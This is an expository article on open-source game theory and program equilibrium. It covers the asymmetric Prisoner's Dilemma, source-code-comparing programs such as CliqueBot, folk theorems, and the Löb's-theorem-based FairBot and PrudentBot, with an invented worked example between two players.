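# Cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code: non-zero-sum games and the asymmetric Prisoner's Dilemma

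## The game: two players submit programs that read each other

Open-source game theory is the study of games between agents that can read each other's source code. Each player submits a program that reads the full text of the opponent's program and then picks an action, whereas in an ordinary game the player picks the action directly. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) named the field in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, which builds on two earlier frameworks. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz published one in 2004, mainly with software on the Internet in mind. Kalai and co-authors published the other in 2010 as a model of commitments, such as legal contracts, between human institutions. For this purpose, a company that can read another company's bylaws is like a program that can read another program.

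Readable code can make cooperation stable in games where ordinary players would betray each other. It is much less clear what should happen when the players can cooperate in several ways and rank them differently.

### The one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Four letters describe what one player can receive:

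- T, the payoff for defecting while the other cooperates;
- R, the payoff when both cooperate;
- P, the payoff when both defect;
- S, the payoff for cooperating while the other defects.

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if T > R > P > S for each player. If the opponent cooperates, a player gets T by defecting but only R by cooperating. If the opponent defects, the player gets P by defecting but only S by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so it *strictly dominates* cooperation. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, because R > P.

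In the one-shot game, neither player can punish a betrayal in a later round. A promise to cooperate does not help either, since the player who made it still gains by breaking it. But the dominance argument rests on the assumption that one player's choice has no effect on the other's, which no longer holds when the players submit programs that can read each other.

### The program game

The *base game* is the ordinary game the players face, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the *program game*, each player submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other program's text and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs under the rules of the base game. The text is always a true copy of the program that runs, so players cannot bluff.

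Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, state this exactly. Let Σ be the set of programs that the players may submit, and write run(π ‖ π′) for the action that program π returns when it reads program π′. If player 1 submits π₁ and player 2 submits π₂, the outcome is the pair of actions

(run(π₁ ‖ π₂), run(π₂ ‖ π₁)),

and U₁(π₁, π₂) and U₂(π₁, π₂) are the payoffs that the base game attaches to that pair. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs (π₁\*, π₂\*) such that

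U₁(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ U₁(π₁, π₂\*) for every π₁ in Σ, and U₂(π₁\*, π₂\*) ≥ U₂(π₁\*, π₂) for every π₂ in Σ.

A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player gains by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

The simplest programs ignore the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues call the one that always cooperates CooperateBot and the one that always defects DefectBot. If players could submit only these two, the program game would be the same as the base game, and defecting would still be the best choice. The game changes when a program's action can depend on the opponent's code. Suppose Bob submits a program that cooperates with some programs and defects against the rest. If Ann submits a program that Bob's cooperates with, and hers cooperates too, she receives R. If she submits DefectBot and Bob's program defects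 against it, she receives P, which is less than R. Always defecting is therefore no longer the best choice against every program Bob might submit.

Ann can't exploit Bob just by writing a program that confirms his cooperation and then defects, because Bob's program reads her whole program, including the line that defects. She needs a program that his program treats as cooperative but that still defects, and if Bob's program is well built, no such program exists.

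Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when players submit programs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any Nash equilibrium of the base game in which no player randomises carries over to the program game, with each player submitting a program that plays their equilibrium action regardless of input. If both players submit DefectBot, neither can do better by switching programs alone, because the other's DefectBot defects whatever it reads. The program game also adds equilibria, some of which are cooperative.

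A program that examines another program may never finish. For example, a program could run its opponent's code and copy the action it returns. Against CooperateBot, it stops quickly and cooperates. Against a copy of itself, each run starts another run and no action is ever returned, so there are no payoffs to compare. Duclaux and colleagues rule this out by assuming that Σ, the set from which both players choose their programs, is *mutually halting*, meaning that every program in the set stops and returns an action when given any program in the set. The copying program can't belong to such a set because it doesn't halt against itself. The proof-searching programs of Critch and colleagues always stop because each looks for proofs only up to a fixed length and takes a default action if it finds none.

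Whether a pair of programs is an equilibrium under this definition depends on Σ, since a richer set offers more ways to deviate. The definition also assumes that each player can work out what a given pair of programs will do. Critch and colleagues doubt that this assumption is safe, because even one match between two fully specified programs can surprise people who have read both. They argue that it makes little sense to say designers are in equilibrium if the designers cannot predict the outcome of a single match.

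### Ann and Bob's game

The definition allows the two players to have different payoffs, although Duclaux and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both have the same payoffs. In an *asymmetric* Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoffs differ, so swapping the players changes the game. The game below is an invented example, and neither its numbers nor the calculations on them come from a published source. Each cell lists Ann's payoff first.

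| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 4, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Ann defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob both have T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, but R is 4 for Ann and 2 for Bob. Both sets of payoffs are in the required order, T > R > P > S, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma for each of them. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 5 by defecting and 4 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. For Bob, the same comparisons are 5 against 2 and 1 against 0. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1.

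The players differ only in R. Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation gains Ann 3 and Bob 1, while betraying a cooperating partner gains Ann 1 and Bob 3. This difference doesn't come from the choice of units. Payoffs of this kind have no natural zero or scale, so Bob's numbers can be shifted or stretched without changing his preferences. But his best and worst payoffs are already 5 and 0, like Ann's, and any shift or stretch that preserves those two values also preserves his 2.

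Each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1 by defecting. Neither can guarantee more, because the other may defect too. An outcome is *individually rational* if it gives each player at least the amount that player can guarantee, which here is 1. An outcome where one player is exploited is not individually rational, because that player gets 0.

The *Pareto frontier* consists of the outcomes at which no player can gain unless another loses. Mutual defection is not on it, since (4, 2) is better for both. Mutual cooperation is on it, and so are the two outcomes in which one player exploits the other: Bob cannot improve on 5, and any change from (0, 5) that helps Ann costs him something. Between these cells lie further points that the players can reach, on average, if a program may randomise:

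- Let Ann always cooperate and let Bob cooperate with probability q. Ann then expects 4q and Bob expects 5 − 3q. As q falls from 1, the outcome moves from (4, 2) towards (0, 5), and at q = ¼ it is (1, 4.25).
- Let Bob always cooperate and let Ann defect with probability p. Ann expects 4 + p and Bob expects 2 − 2p. As p rises from 0, the outcome moves from (4, 2) towards (5, 0), and at p = ½ it is (4.5, 1).

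The individually rational part of the frontier consists of two straight segments, from (1, 4.25) to (4, 2) and from (4, 2) to (4.5, 1). Beyond either end, one player would get less than 1. Starting from mutual cooperation at (4, 2), Bob gains three quarters of a point for every point Ann gives up, but loses two for every point she gains.

The players don't need a shared coin for any of this, because only one of them randomises on each piece. They do need programs that can toss a coin while running. Tennenholtz allowed such programs, as Critch and colleagues note. In Kalai's version, the programs are deterministic and the designers randomise when choosing which program to submit. If the programs are deterministic and the designers don't randomise, Ann and Bob can only end up in one of the four cells of the table.

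### Where the question comes from

The asymmetric game entered this literature through decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent judges each action by what it would cause and treats everything the action cannot influence as fixed. Such an agent defects in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma even against an exact copy of itself in another room, because its choice cannot affect the copy's choice.

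Wei Dai proposed a different approach in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The agent treats its decision as the output of a program, S, and counts everything that follows logically from that output as a consequence. This includes the behaviour of other programs that call S, or that contain different code that always gives the same output as S for the same input. An agent facing its own copy can then reason that the copy will return whatever it returns, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. This approach became *updateless decision theory*, or UDT. It is called updateless because the agent also picks the policy that was best from its prior standpoint, keeping the original weights on all the possibilities even after it learns which situation it is in.

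On 14 November 2010 Vladimir Slepnev, writing as cousin_it in *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), posted a short account of the theory on the forum LessWrong. In the comments a reader asked which problems in decision theory remained open, and Slepnev answered with a list of five. The fifth was the general case of agents that play a non-zero-sum game, one in which a gain for one player need not be a loss for the other, while knowing each other's source code. His example was the Prisoner's Dilemma "with asymmetrized payoffs". (The list also has items about what happens when one player can out-predict the other.)

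He did not say why he picked that example, but the reason is easy to see. The argument from copies works because both copies face the same problem, whereas Ann and Bob face different ones. Even if the same code reasoned for both, it would start from Ann's payoffs in one case and Bob's in the other, so its answer for Ann would not determine its answer for Bob. Symmetry also makes mutual cooperation the obvious outcome to aim for in the usual version of the game, but Ann and Bob's game is not symmetric.

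Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to the thread, thought that the fifth problem could not be solved without a better understanding of *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about facts that one has not worked out, even though they follow from what one already knows. An agent may be uncertain in this way about what its opponent's program will do, even when it has the full source code. Wei Dai returned to the discussion "13 years later", so in about 2023, and wrote that four of the five problems, including the fifth, were definitely still open. His essay *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* appeared on 13 September 2023.

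This was one well-placed person's judgement in a forum comment, and neither he nor Slepnev said what would count as a solution. But six years before Slepnev wrote his list, Tennenholtz had shown how to sustain cooperation between programs, so the open question can hardly have been whether a cooperative equilibrium exists.

### Stability and selection

Two questions about Ann and Bob are easy to confuse. The first, about *stability*, is whether there is a pair of programs that cooperate and neither player would gain by submitting a different one. This has a precise answer for any given base game and set of programs. Causal decision theory is enough to answer it, because Bob's program reads Ann's text, so her choice of program is a cause of what his program does.

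The other question is about *selection*, or which outcome the players should reach if several are stable. It arises because mutual cooperation is not the only stable improvement on mutual defection. A "folk theorem" for program games shows that nearly every individually rational outcome can occur in equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues draw the same distinction in their introduction, writing that where cooperative equilibria exist, one must still explain what leads players to coordinate on them.

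In Ann and Bob's game, Ann would be content with mutual cooperation, which gives (4, 2). Bob might object that he gains little from it and propose instead that she always cooperate while he defects a quarter of the time. This gives (3, 2.75), which is still far better for Ann than mutual defection. Either arrangement can be stable once both players have submitted programs for it, but each player submits a program without seeing the other's. If Ann's program accepts only the first arrangement, Bob's accepts only the second, and both defect otherwise, each player gets 1.

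## Comparing source code, and the theorem that almost any outcome is possible

The oldest way to make cooperation between programs stable is to compare their source code. CliqueBot cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Suppose Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot. Each copy compares the two texts, finds no difference and cooperates, so Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's CliqueBot finds a difference and defects, so Ann gets at most 1 whatever her program does. The same reasoning applies to Bob, who would give up his 2. Neither gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. Tennenholtz (2004) proved this in *Program Equilibrium* for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players have the same payoffs. The proof uses only the fact that R > P for each player, so it also covers Ann and Bob.

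Bob can't get 5 by exploiting Ann, because any program that defects against CliqueBot has a different text, so CliqueBot defects against it. CliqueBot doesn't need to predict what the other program will do or run its code. It only compares two finite texts, so it always halts.

### How a program can know its own text

CliqueBot needs its own text for the comparison, but it cannot contain a full quotation of itself, because the quotation would have to be as long as the whole program around it. One solution is for the programming language to supply the text. Tennenholtz's language has a keyword that stands for the program it appears in, and others that stand for the programs of player 1, player 2 and so on.

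A program can also rebuild its full text from a shorter piece. Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the entire instruction: *Write these words, then write them again in quotation marks: "Write these words, then write them again in quotation marks:"* Programmers call a program that reproduces itself this way a quine. A CliqueBot can use the same trick to assemble its text in memory, then compare it with the opponent's. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives programs direct access to their own source code for convenience, and notes that quines would yield all the same results.

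### Early history

Oesterheld traces CliqueBot to an unpublished 1984 paper by the economist Preston McAfee. J. V. Howard published the idea in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein included it in a 1998 book on bounded rationality, and Tennenholtz named program equilibrium in 2004. Tennenholtz credits the underlying idea to John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC computer, in which a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Von Neumann had co-written the founding book of game theory a year earlier, but decades passed before anyone combined the two ideas.

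Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013), in *Program equilibrium*, describe a BASIC program by Howard that prints "Same Program" when its input is a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise. Howard was motivated partly by biology, where individuals may cooperate because they recognise each other as close relatives, and an identical program is the closest relative possible. He also objected to his own solution on the grounds that two players with the same program are "effectively the same individual", so perhaps they are not really playing a Prisoner's Dilemma.

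The objection has less force in Ann and Bob's game. They may submit the same text, but they choose it separately and want different outcomes. Either could have submitted something else, and the equilibrium argument is about whether doing so would have left that player better off.

Comparing texts also avoids a circularity in conditional promises. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a price $50 below any competitor's. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. If both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma promise to match the other's action, the promises don't settle the outcome, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both fit. The paper therefore lets a player's commitment depend on the other player's commitment, but not on the action that results from it. For example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible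 or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, and a flexible one is aggressive unless the other lawyer is also flexible. The lawyers' types determine how they behave, so there is no circularity, and it is an equilibrium for both spouses to hire flexible lawyers.

### The folk theorem

A program like CliqueBot can use other instructions in place of "cooperate" and "defect". If the texts match, it can play its part in any outcome the players want, and if they differ, it can play whatever hurts the opponent most. Tennenholtz used this to prove a folk theorem for program games, and Rubinstein had also proved one. The term "folk theorem" comes from repeated games, where players can sustain many outcomes by punishing a betrayal in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but a program can punish a deviation in that round because it can read the other program's text before it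 acts.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state Tennenholtz's theorem in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*: a pair of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium if and only if it is individually rational and *feasible without correlation*, meaning that the players can reach it, on average, by randomising independently of each other.

For two players, the proof runs like this. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strategies, possibly random, that produce the target payoffs v₁ and v₂. Let w₁ be the lowest payoff to which player 2 can hold player 1 when player 1 responds as well as possible, and let m₂ be a strategy of player 2 that does it. Define w₂ and m₁ in the same way with the players swapped. The target is individually rational if v₁ ≥ w₁ and v₂ ≥ w₂. Both players submit the same program, which works as follows when player i runs it:

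1. If the opponent's text differs from this one, play mᵢ.
2. Otherwise, play sᵢ.

When both players submit this program, the texts match and the payoffs are v₁ and v₂. If player 1 submits anything else, player 2's program plays m₂, and player 1 gets at most w₁, which is no more than v₁. The same holds for player 2, so neither player can gain by deviating alone, and the pair is an equilibrium.

The converse also holds, so no other payoffs can occur in equilibrium. Two programs that toss separate coins can only produce outcomes that are feasible without correlation. No equilibrium can give player 1 less than w₁, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem she has a strategy that guarantees w₁ whatever the opponent does, and she could submit a program that plays it regardless of input.

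In Ann and Bob's game, the punishment is simply to defect, and w₁ and w₂ are both 1. Suppose they want an arrangement that gives them equal payoffs. If Ann always cooperates and Bob defects with probability 2/7, then

- Ann expects 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 0 = 20/7, or about 2.86;
- Bob expects 5/7 × 2 + 2/7 × 5 = 20/7.

The program that sustains this outcome defects if the two programs' texts differ. If they match, it cooperates when running for Ann and defects with probability 2/7 when running for Bob. A player who submits any other program gets at most 1.

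Bob might want to defect more often than agreed. In an ordinary one-shot game Ann could never catch him, because a single defection is consistent with a probability of either 2/7 or 1. Here Ann's program can read the probability in Bob's code. If Bob changes 2/7 to 3/7, the text changes and Ann's program defects.

Tennenholtz notes that a computer that stores probabilities in k binary digits can only represent them to within 2⁻ᵏ. It can't store 2/7 exactly, because 2/7 has no finite binary expansion, but the error hardly matters. With ten digits, the nearest available probability is 293/1024, which changes each player's expected payoff by less than 0.002.

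### When the players need a shared coin

Ann and Bob don't need a shared coin for this arrangement, because only Bob randomises. One player's private coin is also enough everywhere else on their frontier.

Other games are less convenient. Kalai and colleagues describe one in which each player can fight or relinquish:

| | Player 2 fights | Player 2 relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
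| **Player 1 relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player can guarantee 2 by fighting. The best equal outcome is 5 each, which they get if they use one shared fair coin to decide who fights and who relinquishes. With separate coins, they sometimes both fight and sometimes both relinquish. If each fights with probability x, each expects 10x − 8x², which is at most 3.125. The frontier joins two cells of the payoff table that differ in both players' actions, so the players must switch actions together to stay on it.

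Some versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma also have this feature. If mutual cooperation gave Ann 3 and Bob 1.5, with the other payoffs unchanged, they could raise their combined payoff by tossing one fair coin to decide who exploits whom, which would give each of them 2.5 on average. Ann would lose by this, but a coin weighted towards her could give her 3.25 and Bob 1.75, so both would do better than by cooperating.

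Kalai and colleagues proved a *commitment folk theorem* that covers such cases. For any two-player game, there is a single commitment game whose equilibria yield every individually rational payoff pair that the players could reach with a shared coin. Participation is voluntary, since each player can also play the base game without committing.

The players can create a shared coin toss themselves through a *jointly controlled lottery*, so the theorem doesn't need to assume one. In the fighting game, for example, each player could secretly pick 0 or 1 at random and write the number into their program. Player 1 fights alone if the numbers match, and player 2 fights alone if they don't. As long as one player picks fairly, the toss is fair whatever the other picks, so neither can gain by choosing a particular number. The two programs can now differ in that one digit, so they must allow for it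 when they compare source code.

Kalai and colleagues use deterministic commitment devices, which creates a further difficulty. In some games, such as one where a player tries to copy the other's style and the other tries to avoid being copied, a punishment has to be unpredictable to be effective. But a deterministic device reveals its punishment to any device that reads it. One remedy Kalai and colleagues suggest is to punish any device whose behaviour depends on which punishment it reads. Ann and Bob don't face this problem, because defecting works as a punishment even when the other player expects it.

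*Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2009) extends Tennenholtz's work from loop-free programs to general ones. In its model, a player's payoff shrinks the longer the computation takes. This model also yields a folk theorem for correlated outcomes.

### Too many equilibria

The proof of the folk theorem never assumes that the players have similar payoffs. Unequal payoffs therefore don't destroy cooperative equilibria. What they do is make the players disagree about which one to use. Every row of this table is a program equilibrium of Ann and Bob's game, and so is every arrangement in between:

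| Arrangement | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects with probability 3/4 | 1 | 4.25 |
| Ann cooperates, Bob defects with probability 2/7 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| Both always cooperate | 4 | 2 |
| Bob cooperates, Ann defects with probability 1/2 | 4.5 | 1 |

Ann's payoff rises down the table and Bob's falls. The equilibria also include wasteful outcomes below the frontier. For example, if both programs cooperate half the time, Ann expects 2.5 and Bob expects 2. Mutual cooperation would give Ann 1.5 more without lowering Bob's payoff, but if only one player switches to the better program, the other player's program punishes the switch like any other deviation.

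The target outcome is an input to the construction. Someone has to write it into the program, and the theorem provides no way to choose it. Suppose Ann and Bob have each narrowed the choice to two programs, one that aims for mutual cooperation and one that aims for 20/7 each. If they choose different programs, the texts don't match and both defect. The choice between programs is then itself a game:

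| | Bob aims for (4, 2) | Bob aims for (20/7, 20/7) |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann aims for (4, 2)** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann aims for (20/7, 20/7)** | 1, 1 | 20/7, 20/7 |

Game theorists call a game like this a *battle of the sexes*. Both players want to match, but Ann prefers to match in the top left and Bob in the bottom right. Both matches are equilibria. There is also a third equilibrium in which the players randomise, with Ann aiming for (4, 2) with probability 13/20 and Bob with probability 13/34. They then fail to match about 54% of the time. Ann's expected payoff is about 2.15 and Bob's is about 1.65, so each does worse than if they had accepted the other's preferred match.

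Source-code comparison has therefore turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a coordination problem, and the players still need a way to settle on the same target. The payoffs of 20/7 each are equal only on the scales used to measure Ann's and Bob's preferences, so they are not an obvious compromise. Choosing a target on principle requires a bargaining rule, which the folk theorem does not supply. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that research on program games has concentrated on which equilibria exist and has not studied what happens when players fail to coordinate on one.

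### A difference of one character

Even players who agree on the target can fail to cooperate. Suppose Ann and Bob both want mutual cooperation and each writes a CliqueBot, but Bob's has an extra space at the end of a line. The programs work the same way, except that each checks for its own text. Each finds a mismatch and defects, so both players get 1. Howard had already noticed that added spaces would make a program count as a different type. Cooper and colleagues expect the problem to arise when programmers from different communities write slightly different versions.

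The equilibrium proof doesn't solve this problem, because it starts from two identical texts and shows only that neither player would gain by changing theirs. It doesn't explain how two people who submit programs separately would come to write the same text. They could use a published standard, but they would have to agree on which one. Oesterheld finds that CliqueBot also defects against all four of the more robust cooperative programs he examines, and that they defect against it.

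A natural remedy is to compare what the programs do rather than how they are written. In general this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they behave identically. Nakayama proposed a more limited extension of Howard's program, a "kinship-recognizing program" that cooperates with a class of similar programs as well as exact copies. Its definition is self-referential, because such a program must recognise others of the same kind, so Nakayama used a fixed-point theorem from computability theory to prove that one exists.

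Van der Hoek and colleagues tried to let programs reason directly about each other's behaviour. They drew on *model checking*, a set of methods for automatically checking whether a system has a given property. To keep the reasoning manageable, they replaced ordinary programs with small decision trees. Each branch has a condition, which may refer to what the other player does, and the player takes the branch only if the condition holds. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit the rule "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates".

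If both players submit this rule, each action depends on the other, so neither can be computed first. Van der Hoek and colleagues instead look for *coherent outcomes*, in which every action agrees with the condition attached to it. Checking the four possibilities gives the following:

- If both cooperate, both conditions hold, so the outcome is coherent.
- If both defect, neither condition holds, so this outcome is coherent too.
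- If only one cooperates, that player is cooperating although the other defects, which breaks the rule. Neither of the two outcomes of this kind is coherent.

This removes the dependence on spelling. Bob can write his condition as "it is not the case that Ann does not cooperate" without changing the coherent outcomes. A player with the rule also cannot be exploited. But mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both coherent, and the rules don't determine which one occurs, whereas CliqueBot does determine what will happen. The players' payoffs are therefore undefined until someone adds a way to choose between the outcomes, and until then we cannot test for a program equilibrium.

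Other pairs of rules have no coherent outcome. If Ann's rule is to match Bob and Bob's is to do the opposite of Ann, every combination of actions violates one of the rules, as with the two shops and their advertisements. Deciding whether a set of strategies has any coherent outcome is NP-complete, which means no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome when the dependencies between decisions contain no cycle. That condition is of little help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, because without a cycle at least one player's action does not depend on the other's, and if that player cooperates, the other gains by defecting. Stable cooperation in this framework therefore requires a cycle, which makes the outcome ambiguous.

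The framework also does not address the asymmetry between Ann and Bob. Its conditions refer to actions, not payoffs, and van der Hoek and colleagues leave adding preferences to future work. Its decision trees contain no probabilities either, so Ann and Bob could not use them to write the arrangement in which Bob defects two times in seven.

Later constructions resolve the ambiguity in favour of cooperation. In some, a program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. In others, it simulates the other, with a small chance of stopping at each step. Oesterheld shows that programs of these two kinds can cooperate with each other although their source code has little in common. He also points out that none of these approaches is enough to recover Tennenholtz's folk theorem for games with any number of players.

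## Programs that cooperate when they can prove the other will

FairBot searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues proposed FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) as a replacement for CliqueBot, which defects unless its opponent's source code is identical to its own.

The proofs are written in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of formal axioms for the natural numbers. PA deals only with numbers, but a number can encode a program's text, and arithmetic can describe each step the program takes. PA can therefore express the statement "Bob's program cooperates when it reads Ann's", and may be able to prove it. FairBot has to mention itself in the statement it tries to prove, so it needs its own text, which it can rebuild in the same way as CliqueBot.

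FairBot's moves against simple opponents are easy to work out. CooperateBot has one line of code, and a short proof shows that it cooperates, so FairBot cooperates too. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.

Two copies of FairBot always cooperate with each other. Vladimir Slepnev, whose 2010 list of open problems included the asymmetric game, first proved this in an unpublished draft of 2012. The result isn't obvious, because each copy cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does, which seems circular. Van der Hoek and colleagues met a similar problem with the rule "cooperate if and only if the other player cooperates", which fits both mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot's condition depends instead on whether a *proof* of cooperation exists, and that difference is enough to determine the outcome.

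### Löb's theorem

Write □φ for the statement "PA proves φ". This is also a statement of arithmetic, because numbers can encode proofs as well as programs. One might expect PA to prove □φ → φ, or "if φ is provable, then φ is true", for every statement φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it does so only for statements it can prove anyway:

*If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.*

The proof relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that PA proves □φ → φ. A standard construction gives a sentence Ψ that PA proves is equivalent to □Ψ → φ. In words, Ψ means "If this sentence is provable, then φ."

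1. Suppose PA proves Ψ. Then it proves □Ψ → φ. It also proves □Ψ, because PA can verify any proof that exists. So it proves φ. PA can carry out this reasoning itself, and therefore proves □Ψ → □φ.
2. By assumption, PA proves □φ → φ. Combining this with step 1, it proves □Ψ → φ.
3. That is exactly what Ψ says, so PA proves Ψ.
4. Since PA proves Ψ, it proves □Ψ, and by step 2 it proves φ.

Critch and colleagues outline the same argument with "the agents will cooperate" in place of φ. They admit that it may not satisfy intuition, since Ψ has little to do with the agents. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof that refers to itself as a whole, in the form "this is a proof of φ, so φ is provable, so φ is true." The first of ten open problems in their paper is whether such a proof is possible.

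Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem that will matter later. Let φ be a contradiction, such as 0 = 1. Then □φ → φ means that PA does not prove 0 = 1, which is to say that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved this, it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

### Two copies, then two different programs

Suppose first that Ann and Bob submit the same FairBot. Let φ be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".

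1. If PA proves φ, FairBot's search succeeds and it cooperates with its copy, which makes φ true. So □φ → φ holds.
2. This follows from FairBot's code alone, so PA can prove it.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves φ.
4. Each copy therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

Step 2 avoids the circularity because PA can prove what FairBot would do if the search succeeded, even without a proof that it does succeed.

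Barasz and colleagues point out that this proof takes advantage of the two programs being the same. They give a second proof that does not. Let A be the statement "Ann's program cooperates with Bob's" and B the statement "Bob's program cooperates with Ann's". Each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does. PA can then prove each of the following lines:

1. □B → A, and □A → B. (These follow from the two programs' code.)
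2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). (This combines the two parts of line 1.)
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). (A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.)
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)
5. A and B. (This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.)

Since PA proves both A and B, both searches succeed. Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2.

This proof doesn't compare the two programs' texts, so an extra space at the end of a line no longer matters. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues give a historical example in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, a shorter account of the same work. Howard wrote his CliqueBot in BASIC, while McAfee specified his as a formula in the theory of computable functions. These two CliqueBots would have defected against each other, but a FairBot in BASIC cooperates with a FairBot in McAfee's notation.

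The two programs can use different proof systems, as long as both systems can prove everything that some common system proves. Löb's theorem must apply to the common system, and the common system must be able to prove that the other two prove everything it does. For example, Barasz and colleagues show that a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent cooperates with a FairBot using PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, even though the two axioms contradict each other.

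### Exploitation, and opponents that always cooperate

No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system is *sound*, meaning that everything the system proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof that the opponent cooperates, and if the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate. An unsound system might prove something false, so FairBot could cooperate with an opponent that defects.

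Two FairBots are therefore a program equilibrium. When Bob submits FairBot, Ann gets 4 if both programs cooperate and at most 1 if Bob's defects. She can't get 5, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects. For the same reason, Bob can't get more than 2 against Ann's FairBot.

Barasz and colleagues consider it a defect that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which would cooperate anyway. In the running example, Ann would score 1 point more by defecting against CooperateBot, and Bob would score 3 more. They expect some readers to see FairBot's cooperation as a virtue and answer with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold must decide whether to go out and infect others. The cold virus could in principle mutate and put the person in hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma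 in which the virus is a CooperateBot, and few people would feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. The example depends on nobody caring about the virus's interests. If CooperateBot's payoff goes to Bob, the only reason to exploit it is that doing so raises Ann's payoff.

PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot while still cooperating with FairBot. It makes two checks and cooperates only if both succeed:

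1. PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
2. PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so it fails the second check and PrudentBot defects against it. The first check alone makes PrudentBot unexploitable.

The second check needs PA+1 because of opponents like FairBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA can't prove this. A proof would have to show that FairBot's search fails, meaning that PA has no proof of "DefectBot cooperates". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that one, and FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot. So proving that the search fails requires ruling out an inconsistency in PA, which PA cannot do. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it can prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot.

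The same reasoning shows that PrudentBot itself passes the second check. Against an opponent that passes this check, PrudentBot behaves exactly like FairBot, cooperating if PA proves that the opponent cooperates. The five-line proof therefore applies both to two PrudentBots and to PrudentBot against FairBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both checks, it would defect against its own copy.

Barasz and colleagues prove that a program needs something like a check on how its opponent treats a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against CooperateBot. Consider a program whose action depends only on what PA can prove about the opponent's action towards it. If PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates in return, just as it proves that CooperateBot cooperates. The program cannot distinguish the two, so it must cooperate with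 both.

No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. For any program X, someone can write an opponent that defects against X and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot does better against it than PrudentBot does. They doubt that anyone would meet a TrollBot in practice, but they have no formal criterion that excludes such opponents and still allows a useful definition of "best".

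### Searches that have to stop

FairBot in this form cannot run on a real computer. There are infinitely many possible proofs, so a search that finds nothing never ends, and FairBot never reaches the step where it defects. Barasz and colleagues therefore define their agents as formulas of arithmetic, where a true formula means the agent cooperates and a false one means it defects. They wrote that all their tools had equally useful versions for proofs of limited length, and that with the right settings all their theorems would hold for real programs. LaVictoire and colleagues made the same claim. In 2022, however, Critch and colleagues wrote that they did not know whether existing results in logic were strong enough to give versions of all these agents that search only proofs of limited length.

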